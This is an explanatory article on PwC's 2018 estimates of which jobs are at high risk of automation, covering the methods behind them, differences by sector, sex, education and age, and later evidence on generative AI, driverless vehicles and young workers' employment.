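# Who Is Most Exposed to Automation? The 2018 PwC Findings of John Hawksworth and Colleagues

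## How did PwC estimate who is exposed to automation?

The accounting and consulting firm PwC published *Will robots really steal our jobs?* in February 2018. The report estimates how many existing jobs machines could take over by the mid-2030s, and who holds them. It covers 29 countries: Singapore, Russia and 27 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The lead author was John Hawksworth, then PwC's chief economist, who wrote it with Richard Berriman, a machine learning specialist at the firm, and Saloni Goel.

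Hawksworth and Berriman tried out the method in PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (March 2017), which covered the UK, the US, Germany and Japan. The 2018 report extended it to the jobs of more than 200,000 workers who had answered PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. PIAAC records the tasks people do at work, along with their education, age and sex. It has no question on whether a machine could do the job, so PwC relied on judgements that researchers in Oxford had made in 2013 about 70 American occupations.

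### The Oxford labels

Those judgements come from *The Future of Employment* by Frey and Osborne (2013). The two Oxford researchers started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine learning specialists, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, assuming plenty of data, and a 0 if not. In *Behind the headline number*, the economists Coelli and Borland (2019) counted 37 occupations that were given a 1.

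To extend the labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET scores for abilities and working conditions that they expected to make a job hard to automate. Three concern handling objects, such as finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Two concern creativity, and four concern dealing with people, such as negotiation and caring for others. They then trained a classifier, a statistical model that sorts cases into classes, to predict the labels from the nine scores. For an occupation with scores x, the model produces a number f(x), which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))) converts into a probability. When they trained the model on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, it scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

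Frey and Osborne estimated a single probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They classed occupations above 70% as "high risk", and these accounted for 47% of American jobs. PwC used the same threshold so that readers could compare the results.

PwC also inherited the Oxford group's labels, some of which look odd. Coelli and Borland singled out accountants and auditors, whom the Oxford group had marked as fully automatable, though much of their listed work consists of interpreting records and interviewing staff. The experts were asked about the equipment of 2013, so later advances in AI don't bear on whether that label was right. The share of jobs counted as high risk also depends on the 70% threshold. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, that share of American jobs falls from 64% with a threshold of 50% to 31% with a threshold of 90%.

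### From occupations to individual workers

Two people with the same job title often do different work, but Frey and Osborne's method gives them the same probability of automation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) argues that this overstates the danger. For instance, Frey and Osborne give bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability, but only 24% of these clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact.

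Arntz and her co-authors therefore applied the Oxford probabilities to individual workers in the American part of PIAAC. The survey data identify only broad occupational groups, so each worker matched several of the 702 occupations and hence several probabilities. They used an iterative procedure to deal with these multiple matches.

1. Enter each worker once for every matching occupation, and give these copies equal weights that add up to one.
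2. Fit a model that predicts the probability from the worker's tasks and from other characteristics, such as education, income and size of firm.
3. Compare the prediction for each worker with the candidate probabilities, and shift weight towards the candidates closest to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

The model in step 2 is "fractional", meaning its target can be any value between 0 and 1, whereas Frey and Osborne had trained theirs on yes-or-no labels. Arntz and colleagues treated the final predictions as each worker's risk of automation and found that 9% of American jobs had a risk above 70%. They then applied the same model to 20 other countries.

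Hawksworth and Berriman rebuilt this dataset and reproduced the result. They then used the loop only to set the weights, which show which of the matching occupations suited each worker best. To make the predictions, they trained a new classifier on the weighted American data, recalibrated it on the original American sample and applied it to the other countries. Its inputs were the tasks in a job and the characteristics of the worker, including education. This method put 38% of American jobs and 30% of British jobs at high risk. The technical annex does not give the type of classifier, the full list of variables or the classifier's accuracy, so outsiders cannot rerun the method.

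### Why the same labels gave 47%, 9% and 38%

All three American figures derive from the same 70 labels. Much of the gap between them comes from how widely each model spreads its predictions, because the headline number counts only jobs with more than a 70% chance of automation. Suppose two models both predict an average risk of 50% across ten jobs. If the first gives every job a 50% chance, none are counted, but if the second gives five jobs a 90% chance and the rest 10%, five are counted.

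Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while those of Arntz and her co-authors clustered in the middle. Arntz and her co-authors attributed this to most jobs mixing tasks that machines can do with tasks they cannot. PwC thought it was an artefact of a weak model, because a model with little useful information about workers minimises its error by predicting close to the average, whatever the jobs are like. Hawksworth and Berriman reran the procedure with three sets of variables, each of which predicted better than the one before. As prediction improved, the probabilities spread out towards 0 and 1, and the share of jobs above 70% rose.

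That is good evidence that the 9% estimate depends on the choice of variables, but weaker evidence that 38% is more accurate. "Better prediction" here means a closer match to Frey and Osborne's own probabilities. A closer match necessarily moves the estimate towards their 47%, and a perfect match would reproduce their curve, along with the assumption that all bookkeepers run the same risk.

Later work partly supports each side. Coelli and Borland doubted that differences between workers in the same occupation explain the drop to 9%. They attributed most of it to PIAAC's 39 broad occupational groups, which blur differences between occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, had held to the original explanation that counting the variety of tasks within occupations lowers the American figure from 38% to 9%, all else equal. (That 38% is their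 own starting point and is unrelated to PwC's.) The comparison alone does not answer PwC's criticism of the model behind the 9%.

The most direct test comes from Austria. In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) collected new labels from 35 experts and fitted both kinds of model to PIAAC data. The yes-or-no model put 45% of Austrian workers at high risk, and the fractional model put 12%. When they gave everyone in an occupation the same typical set of tasks, the fractional figure rose to 20%. Variety within occupations therefore lowered the share by 8 points, while the switch of model lowered it by 33. This supports PwC's view that modelling choices drive much of the disagreement. But Lorenz and colleagues also found that the fractional model predicted somewhat better on data not used to fit it, and they concluded that the lower shares are more plausible.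 The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the fractional model was tested on the average of the experts' votes and the yes-or-no model only on their clear majorities.

The OECD's own 2018 estimate was also at the low end. In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) used a finer classification of occupations and variables closer to Frey and Osborne's list of obstacles. They measured the link between tasks and risk in Canada, where PIAAC has detailed occupation codes, and applied it to other countries. They found one job in seven at high risk overall and 10% in the US, according to a March 2018 policy brief (OECD, 2018). If broad occupational groups had been the main cause of the 9% estimate, finer codes should have raised the figure much more, although Nedelkoska and Quintini also changed the variables.

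None of these totals is reliable enough to quote alone, but there is some reason to trust PwC's comparisons between groups of workers more than its overall percentages. When Lorenz and his co-authors changed models, the gaps between broad occupations shrank but their ranking hardly changed, though this was only one test in one country.

### The three waves

In its 2018 report, PwC added a timetable that divided the period up to the mid-2030s into three overlapping waves of automation, each involving a different kind of task.

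| Wave | Runs to | Tasks that machines take over | Jobs at high risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | early 2020s | simple computation, analysis of structured data | about 3% |
| Augmentation | late 2020s | routine clerical work, exchange of information, moving objects in semi-controlled places such as warehouses | about 20% |
| Autonomy | mid-2030s | physical work and manual dexterity, problem solving in changing surroundings such as road traffic | about 30% |

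The percentages are cumulative averages across the 29 countries, so the 30% includes the 20%, which includes the 3%. By the mid-2030s the national figures range from 22% in Finland and South Korea to 44% in Slovakia. PwC attributed these differences to how many people each country employs in industries that are easy to automate, and to how each country organises work within the same industry, which can leave workers with more automatable jobs. Countries' rankings can also change over time. In the Algorithm wave, 4% of jobs are at high risk in Japan and 1% in Turkey, but by the end of the Autonomy wave the figures are 24% in Japan and 33% in Turkey.

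PwC had to estimate these dates itself, because PIAAC and the Oxford labels didn't supply them and Frey and Osborne had said only "perhaps a decade or two". It first simulated the labels under a range of scenarios that varied how automatable particular tasks and occupations were. It then used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates a whole economy in which prices, wages and output adjust to one another. PwC had built this model earlier to estimate the economic impact of AI. Feedback from the model let the number of jobs at high risk vary from year to year between 2018 and 2037. The annex does not set out the scenarios, but PwC cautions there that the results give only a broad indication of how automation might spread and are not "precise point estimates for particular future years".

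The timetable is thus the most speculative part of the work. It relies on the labels, the matching of occupations and the classifier, and adds assumptions about the speed of technological change. PwC had no past wave of AI to check it against.

### What the percentages measure

When PwC reports the percentage of a group's jobs at high risk, the figure is usually the median of the 29 national estimates. Cyprus counts as much as the United States in this median, which can differ a good deal from the figure for any one country.

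The estimate also counts every job above a 70% risk of automation in full, so it includes a job at 71% but not one at 69%. It does not forecast how many jobs will be lost. The estimates rest mainly on technical feasibility, and PwC expected actual automation to be lower. A robot that could do a job may cost more than the worker, the law may forbid it, or the employer may never buy it. The count covers only existing jobs and leaves out the new ones that PwC expected automation to create.

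Most recent research on who is affected by AI measures something different, usually called AI exposure, which is the extent to which AI can do or assist with the tasks in a job. It doesn't measure whether the job could disappear, so a translator who drafts with AI and one whom AI replaces are both highly exposed. The two measures can rank people in opposite orders. PwC gave highly educated workers a low risk of automation, whereas Lane (2024), in the OECD paper *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, expected graduates in white-collar occupations to face disruption because AI can automate non-routine cognitive work. Lane added that the evidence up to then did not suggest that AI had lowered overall employment, even in those occupations.

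Exposure studies, like the dispute over the 9%, show that job titles are a poor guide to what people do. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025), a working paper that draws partly on PIAAC, finds that differences in the tasks people do explain about 78% of the variation in exposure between countries, and differences in the mix of occupations only 22%. Earlier studies that assumed that people do the same tasks everywhere had therefore overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries.

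## How did the risk differ by sector, and between men and women?

Much of the difference between sectors also comes from the tasks their workers do. PwC estimated that by the mid-2030s 52% of existing jobs in transport and storage would be at high risk of automation, compared with 45% in manufacturing, 34% in wholesale and retail trade, 21% in health and social work and 8% in education. PwC attributed the difference in risk between men and women mainly to the sectors they work in.

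### Why some sectors are easier to automate

PwC grouped the tasks that workers reported in PIAAC into six kinds and calculated each kind's share of the work in each sector. Its figures for three sectors are below. Not all of the totals are 100%, because of rounding.

| Kind of task | Manufacturing | Finance and insurance | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20% | 6% | 10% |
| Routine | 31% | 28% | 26% |
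| Computation | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Management | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Social | 12% | 16% | 21% |
| Literacy | 2% | 4% | 7% |

Manual and routine tasks make up about half of the work in manufacturing but just over a third in education. Social and literacy tasks have twice the share in education that they have in manufacturing. PwC expected that machines would eventually do manual and routine work faster and more accurately than people. It thought social skills, empathy and creativity would be harder to replace, even with another 10 to 20 years of progress.

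Sectors differ much less in their tasks than in their risk. Routine work takes up 31% of the time in manufacturing and 26% in education, yet the share of jobs at high risk is more than five times as large in manufacturing. The qualifications that jobs require explain some of the remaining gap, since PwC named them as the other main driver of a sector's risk. The 70% threshold can also magnify small differences in tasks, because jobs just below it do not count as high risk.

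The rate varies even more by occupation than by sector, from 6% for senior officials and managers to about 64% for machine operators and assemblers, a group that includes drivers. Sectors vary less because each employs people in different occupations. A hospital, for example, needs clerks and cleaners as well as doctors. Machine operators and assemblers hold 43% of the jobs in transport and storage and 20% of those in manufacturing, but almost none in education, where 70% of staff are teachers.

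If 64% of the machine operators and assemblers in transport are at high risk, they account for about 28 percentage points of the 52% of the sector's jobs at high risk. The same rough calculation for manufacturing gives only 13 points out of 45%, so most of the risk there comes from other workers, such as clerks and skilled tradespeople.

The same occupation can also carry different risks in different sectors. PwC found that professionals in health and social work had a clearly lower risk than those in wholesale and retail, while service and sales workers had about the same risk in both. Health therefore has a low rate partly because it employs more professionals and partly because their work is harder to automate.

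### Rates and numbers of jobs

A small sector with a high rate can have fewer jobs at risk than a large sector with a lower rate. The table below combines PwC's rates with each sector's share of employment. PwC gave construction's rate only by country, and 39% is the median of those figures.

| Sector | Jobs in the sector at high risk | Sector's share of all jobs | High-risk jobs per 1,000 jobs in the economy |
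|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 45% | 14% | 63 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 34% | 14% | 48 |
| Construction | 39% | 8% | 31 |
| Transport and storage | 52% | 5% | 26 |
| Health and social work | 21% | 11% | 23 |
| Education | 8% | 9% | 7 |

Manufacturing has more than twice as many high-risk jobs as transport, even though a smaller share of its jobs are at high risk. Of every 1,000 jobs, 140 are in manufacturing, and 45% of those, or 63, are at high risk. Transport has 50 jobs, of which 52%, or 26, are at high risk. Shops and wholesalers also have more high-risk jobs than transport.

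The last column is only illustrative, because each rate and each employment share is a separate median across 29 countries, and the country with the median rate may not have the median share. Rates also vary widely between countries. In manufacturing, they range from 31% in South Korea to 58% in Slovakia, and in wholesale and retail from 21% in Russia to 51% in the United States. In construction, the rate is 23% in the UK and New Zealand but 58% in Lithuania.

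### Finance and clerks first, machine operators later

PwC expected automation to reach finance and insurance first. In the Algorithm wave, which automates simple calculation, 8% of the sector's jobs are at high risk by the early 2020s, compared with an average of 3% across all sectors. Finance is more exposed to this wave because computation makes up 20% of its work, about 1.6 times the average. Its rate then levels off at just over 30% in the early 2030s, well below the rates for transport and manufacturing.

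The risk to clerical workers rises even faster early on. PwC put 10% of their jobs at high risk in the Algorithm wave, 49% by the end of the Augmentation wave and 54% by the end of the Autonomy wave. The group includes typists, customer service clerks and people who record numbers or stock. Much of their work is filling in forms and passing on information, which are tasks typically automated in the Augmentation wave. Machine operators and assemblers have a larger share of jobs at high risk only in the 2030s.

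Computation alone does not explain why clerks come first. It takes up 15% of clerks' work and 17% of professionals' work, yet PwC put only about 10% of professionals' jobs at high risk even in the long run. PwC argued that professionals do more complex calculations and that their education helps them adapt to new technology. Readers cannot confirm the first claim from the published figures, because PwC's six kinds of task do not separate simple from complex computation.

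### Why women's jobs come first and men's later

PwC expected automation to affect a larger share of women's jobs than men's in the 2020s, but a larger share of men's by the mid-2030s. The cumulative rates below come from *Education and retraining critical to help workers adjust to future waves* (2018), the press release that accompanied PwC's report. Each wave adds the difference between its rate and the previous wave's.

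| Wave | Women's jobs at high risk by then | Men's jobs at high risk by then | Added for women | Added for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4% | 2% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Augmentation | 23% | 16% | 19 points | 14 points |
| Autonomy | 26% | 34% | 3 points | 18 points |

Women face a higher risk early on mainly because of office work. In most industries a larger proportion of women than of men work as clerks, and the rate for clerks rises by 39 points in the Augmentation wave. It rises by only 5 points in the Autonomy wave, which instead affects drivers, factory workers and builders, most of whom are men. Many women work in health and education, where the long-run rates are low.

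At the end of the Augmentation wave, the share of jobs at risk is 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. During the Autonomy wave, the men's share rises by 15 points more than the women's. If both rise steadily, they meet a little before the middle of that wave, in the early 2030s.

The forecasts for women and men therefore depend on different technologies. The share of women's jobs at risk reaches 23% by the late 2020s, which is 88% of its eventual 26%. The men's share reaches 16% by then, which is 47% of its eventual 34%. Most of the women's figure depends on software for office work. More than half of the men's figure depends on robots and driverless vehicles that PwC expected in the 2030s, the most speculative part of its timetable.

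PwC's explanation fits its sector and occupation rates, but PwC did not calculate the gap between men and women in the same occupation. Its published figures therefore don't show how much of the 8-point long-run gap comes from men and women working in different sectors and occupations, and how much from other differences. The forecast also assumes that men and women will keep the mix of jobs they held at the time of the survey. If more women became drivers or more men became nurses, the gap would narrow.

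### Differences between countries

In 28 of the 29 countries, a larger share of men's jobs than women's is at high risk of automation in the long run, a pattern PwC called "reasonably consistent". The exception is Singapore, where 28% of women's jobs and 24% of men's are at high risk. Men's share is higher by 25 percentage points in Lithuania and 20 in Russia, but by only 2 in the United States and New Zealand.

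A person's country can affect their risk more than their sex does. The risk for American women is 37%, higher than for men in 18 of the 29 countries, including the UK.

PwC did not explain why Singapore differs, but its own sector rates suggest part of the answer.

| Country | Women | Men | Construction | Wholesale and retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 30% | 55% | 58% | 39% |
| Russia | 13% | 33% | 45% | 21% |
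| UK | 26% | 34% | 23% | 42% |
| United States | 37% | 39% | 34% | 51% |
| Singapore | 28% | 24% | 26% | 38% |

Construction employs mostly men, while shops employ many women. In Lithuania and Russia, construction jobs are far more automatable than jobs in wholesale and retail, which widens the gap in risk between men and women. In Singapore, wholesale and retail has a higher rate than both construction and manufacturing, where 33% of jobs are at high risk. Across all 29 countries, men's long-run rate averages 4 points above women's in the seven where wholesale and retail has a higher rate than construction, and 10 points above in the other 22. Austria is one exception, with a much higher rate in construction than in retail but a gap of only 5 points between men and women.

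### Later evidence on women's exposure to AI

PwC made its forecast before generative AI came into wide use. Studies of that technology support the prediction that automation would affect women's office work first. In May 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and a Polish research institute published an index of how far generative AI can do the tasks in each occupation. According to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), the most exposed jobs make up 4.7% of women's employment worldwide and 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries, they make up 9.6% of women's employment, nearly three times the share for men. Like PwC, the ILO attributed the gap mainly to women holding more of the clerical and administrative jobs.

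This gap is wider than the one PwC expected. PwC estimated that 23% of women's jobs and 16% of men's would be at high risk by the late 2020s, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The difference is not surprising, since PwC's Augmentation wave also includes robots that move goods in warehouses, whereas the ILO considered only generative AI. For the same reason, the ILO's index cannot be used to test whether men's risk will overtake women's in the 2030s. The ILO's 9.6% also cannot be used to confirm or refute PwC's 23%, because the first measures exposure and the second measures high risk.

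An ILO brief from March 2026 counted occupations rather than workers. It classed 29% of female-dominated occupations as exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones, according to Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report*. Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026) reported that women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries analysed.

PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025), an annual study of AI and jobs, found a similar pattern, with more women than men in AI-exposed jobs in all 24 countries it compared. Its definition of exposure is broader than the ILO's category of most exposed jobs because it includes work in which AI mainly assists an expert, such as surgery, as well as work that AI can largely do itself, such as customer service. The result is therefore weaker support for the 2018 forecast, which concerned jobs that machines could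 take over.

The ILO expected generative AI to change most exposed jobs rather than eliminate them, though it warned that partial automation could leave clerical workers with fewer responsibilities, stagnant pay and less security. In *The Fearless Future*, PwC used online job advertisements to track demand for workers between 2019 and 2024. Demand grew by 38% on average in the more exposed occupations and by 65% in the less exposed ones. Keyboard clerks and information and communication technology professionals were the only exposed occupations in which demand did not grow worldwide.

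The result for keyboard clerks fits the 2018 forecast well. PwC had placed professionals among the safest workers, so the result for technology professionals fits less well, although PwC expected automation to reduce the need for many programming languages in the 2020s. Job advertisements measure demand for new staff, not the number of people in work, and that demand can fall for reasons other than AI.

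Company data also show no sign of a general loss of jobs. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) reports that headcount grew by 52% at the companies most able to use AI and by 36% at the least exposed. But a growing company can still cut its clerical staff, so these company-wide figures do not show what has happened to the jobs in which PwC expected women to be most at risk.

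### Driverless taxis and trucks in late 2026

The forecast for men depends partly on driverless vehicles, which PwC expected to operate at scale across the economy by the mid-2030s. Driverless taxis are already in regular commercial use. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, served 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas and cited Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each, which total at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco. In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride.

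California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from state regulator data that Waymo provided about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Between July and September, its remote staff helped cars about four times for every 100 rides, and 48% of the miles were driven without a passenger.

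These figures mainly concern whether machines can do the work, which is also what PwC's percentages mostly measure. Machines can already provide taxi rides within a defined area, well before PwC's date for the Autonomy wave to mature. It is less clear whether driverless taxis are cheaper than human drivers. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division has other businesses, so not all of that loss is Waymo's.

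Trucks are further behind. The autonomous vehicles of Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Aurora also had an agreement to supply 500 trucks to the haulage company Hirschbach. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, described this as a memorandum of understanding for 2027 and 2028, and put Aurora's second-quarter revenue at just $2 million. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026. Its manufacturing partner, Roush, aimed to be producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

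Driverless trucks will not necessarily put drivers out of work as fast as they are introduced. Paxton noted that haulage companies find it increasingly hard to recruit drivers despite good wages, so some of the new trucks may fill vacancies. Driving is also only part of the work that PwC expected machines to take over from men. Manufacturing and construction together have more high-risk jobs than transport, and progress with driverless vehicles is a poor guide to when robots will be able to do those jobs.

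## How did the risk differ by education and age?

Many of the drivers PwC expected machines to replace in the 2030s left education early. PwC found in 2017 that 34% of UK workers in transport and storage had low education, compared with 19% of all UK workers. Low education means GCSE level or below (exams British pupils usually take at 16), high education means a degree or above, and medium education is anything in between.

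Education made the largest difference of all the worker characteristics PwC compared in 2018. By the mid-2030s, 44% of jobs held by people with low education would be at high risk, compared with 36% for people with medium education and 11% for graduates.

Graduates have the lowest rate in all 29 countries. People with low education usually have the highest. The exceptions are Ireland, Greece and South Korea, where people with medium education have a higher rate, and Cyprus, where the two groups tie at 38%.

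| Country | Low education | Medium education | High education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 63% | 47% | 13% |
| United States | 47% | 46% | 21% |
| UK | 47% | 35% | 12% |
| Chile | 35% | 29% | 5% |
| South Korea | 24% | 26% | 9% |
| Greece | 24% | 30% | 10% |

In the United States, staying in education longer makes almost no difference to the risk of automation unless it leads to a degree. In the UK, the rate is 12 percentage points lower for workers with medium education than for those with low education. American graduates have a rate of 21%, nearly the same as Greeks with low education.

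In its 2017 figures for the UK, PwC put 6.2 million high-risk jobs in the medium-education group, 3 million in the low-education group and 1.2 million among graduates. The medium group had the most because it included about half of all British workers, although the low group had the highest rate of risk.

Education makes a much larger difference to men's risk of automation than to women's. Among people with low education, PwC put 52% of men's jobs and 29% of women's at high risk. Among graduates, the figures were 11% for men and 12% for women. The overall 8-point gap between men and women therefore comes from people without degrees. Men with low education often work as machine operators or in skilled trades, while women with low education more often work in sales, personal services and cleaning. Male and female graduates have more similar occupations.

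Men with low or medium education are the least affected group in the Algorithm wave, because they do little computation. By the end of the Augmentation wave, their rates are close to those of women with the same education. The rates for men with low education become much higher than women's only in the Autonomy wave.

### Does education itself make a job safer?

PwC said the rate was low among graduates because their tasks are harder to automate, they are more likely to hold senior posts that require human judgement, and they adapt more easily to new technology.

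The PwC report's figures by occupation support the argument about tasks. Machine operators and assemblers spend 63% of their time on manual and routine tasks, compared with 35% for professionals. The argument about seniority is also plausible, since someone has to supervise the new systems.

Adaptability is a weaker explanation for graduates' lower risk, because PwC estimated the share of existing jobs that could be automated. If a machine takes over an accountant's work and the accountant retrains as a teacher, the accounting job has still gone. Adaptability can therefore reduce the harm automation does to graduates without making their existing jobs less automatable.

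Part of the gap also comes from the method. PwC's model uses education as well as tasks, so it can assign different risks to two people who report identical tasks but have different education. This may be reasonable, because PIAAC measures tasks crudely and a degree may indicate that someone's calculations or reports are harder than the survey shows. But the model learned the link between education and lower risk from labels that the Oxford group assigned in 2013. If the group underrated how well machines would do graduates' work, the model's estimates of graduates' risk would be too low in every country.

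PwC illustrated the effect of education by comparing two British sectors. In the 2017 estimates, 44% of jobs in wholesale and retail were at high risk, compared with 17% in health and social work. Yet workers in both sectors spend 31% of their time on routine tasks and 10% on computation, and the shares for the other four kinds of task differ by no more than 4 percentage points. PwC concluded that job requirements, above all educational requirements, caused most of the difference in risk.

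We can roughly estimate how much of the difference in risk workers' own education explains by assuming that everyone faces the average British rate for their education level: 46% for low, 36% for medium and 12% for high.

| Sector | Low | Medium | High | Rate predicted from education | PwC's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail | 28% | 57% | 15% | 35% | 44% |
| Health and social work | 11% | 56% | 33% | 29% | 17% |

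The predicted gap is 6 points but the actual gap is 27, so most of it must come from something other than the qualifications people hold. The jobs' own requirements may explain some of it. In health, 44% of jobs have high educational requirements and 48% require more than a year's experience, compared with 14% and 32% in retail. The broad task categories may also hide differences between jobs. Washing a patient is harder to automate than stacking a shelf, even if both count as manual work, and PwC put 38% of sales workers' jobs at high risk but only 18% of personal care workers' jobs.

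In finance, too, the published rates cannot separate the effects of education and tasks, because both differ between American and British workers. PwC put 61% of American jobs in finance and insurance at high risk, compared with 32% of British ones. It attributed the gap to the higher education of British finance professionals, many of whom work in international markets, and also judged the work of American retail finance staff to be more routine. Rerunning the model without education would help separate the two effects, but neither PwC report includes such a result.

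### Age matters little until sex is added

The differences by age are much smaller than those by education. In the UK, PwC estimated that 32% of jobs held by workers under 25 were at high risk of automation, compared with 28% for those aged 25 to 54 and 36% for those aged 55 and over. Across all 29 countries, the median rates for these groups are 33%, 28% and 33%. The youngest group has a higher rate than the oldest in 14 countries, a lower rate in 14, and the same rate in the Netherlands. In Japan, the rate is 30% for the youngest group and 21% for the oldest, while in Finland it is 17% and 26%.

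These averages combine very different figures for young men (46%) and young women (20%). PwC found that young men and women were spread across sectors much like older workers of the same sex, so it looked for the cause in their occupations within each sector. In wholesale and retail, 22% of young men and almost no young women work in skilled trades. In the same sector, 82% of young women and 44% of young men work in service and sales jobs.

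This explains the direction of the gap better than its size. Sales work is not especially safe in PwC's estimates. PwC had put the risk for British sales workers at 38%, nearly twice the rate for young women. It published the occupational breakdown for this sector only, so readers cannot check how much of the 26-point gap comes from differences in occupation.

### The 2021 study for the British government

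Hawksworth and Berriman returned to the subject in PwC's *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment* (2021), written with several colleagues for the government's business department. This time PwC collected its own labels at a workshop in July 2019, where 13 experts voted on the same 70 occupations that the Oxford group had judged. PwC asked them whether digital technologies available within 20 years could automate all or most of the tasks in each occupation and, if so, when adoption would be wide enough to make most of its workers unnecessary.

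A majority of the new panel judged 42 of the 70 occupations automatable, differing from the Oxford labels in only eight cases. The panel added six occupations, including waiters, flight attendants and event planners, and removed surveyors and farm labour contractors.

With these labels, PwC estimated that about 7% of British jobs would be at high risk after 5 years, 18% after 10 and just under 30% after 20. The last figure is very close to its 2017 estimate of 30%, but it only modestly confirms that estimate, because 62 of the 70 labels were the same and PwC again used PIAAC to extend them to other workers.

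PwC estimated where jobs would be created as well as lost, which earlier studies had not done. In its main scenario, PwC assumed that gains and losses would balance across the economy, so a net gain for one group implies a net loss for another. Because of this assumption, the scenario can show how AI might redistribute work but not whether it will reduce total employment.

Net effects improved with education and were positive for graduates. PwC read this as a continuation of skill-biased technological change, which raises demand for educated workers relative to others. It found little difference between men and women. Age also made little difference, except that PwC projected jobs held by people aged 16 to 24 would fall by around 6% over 20 years. It warned that entry-level jobs might be more likely to be automated.

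PwC did not think automation was a serious problem for the youngest workers, because most people hold the kinds of jobs they do only for a time, and many of those jobs need mobility and perception, which robots lack. This reasoning fits jobs in shops, kitchens and restaurants, where PwC found many of the youngest workers, but it applies much less to the junior office jobs that graduates take as the first step in a career.

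### Generative AI and young workers

Generative AI is good at work that people learn from books and courses, so graduates are more exposed to it on average. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted American occupations into five groups by exposure. In the least exposed group, graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation.

The three Stanford economists then examined employment using records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace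 with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mainly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs and did not dismiss more of them. Earlier versions of the paper gave figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points in about a year.

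Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that can be written down than knowledge that comes from practice. If they are right, PwC's argument about seniority has held up better than its argument about education, because a degree gives a 23-year-old plenty of written knowledge but little experience. The young people affected also differ from those PwC expected, since its high rate for young men came largely from manual work.

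The Stanford team does not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and education is one of the main reasons for doubt. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the team adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9 points, and in a second sample it fell from 19 points to a statistically insignificant 6. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Alternatively, AI may have its effect through education, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the team wanted to measure.

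The timing is also in dispute. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025 and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. The change closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In a model that allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

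Unemployment claims are a poor guide to graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. Graduates whose courses had covered more of what AI can do found work faster after the release, so this kind of education did not seem to be a handicap.

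This is strong evidence against treating November 2022 as the moment everything changed. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the job histories end in December 2024 and the Stanford gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the 18-point difference barely changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how later rate rises affected office work.

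They acknowledge that exposed occupations were already following a different trend. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations during the pandemic, then returned to its earlier level by late 2022. A correction after a boom should have ended there, but the relative decline continued for about another 17 points.

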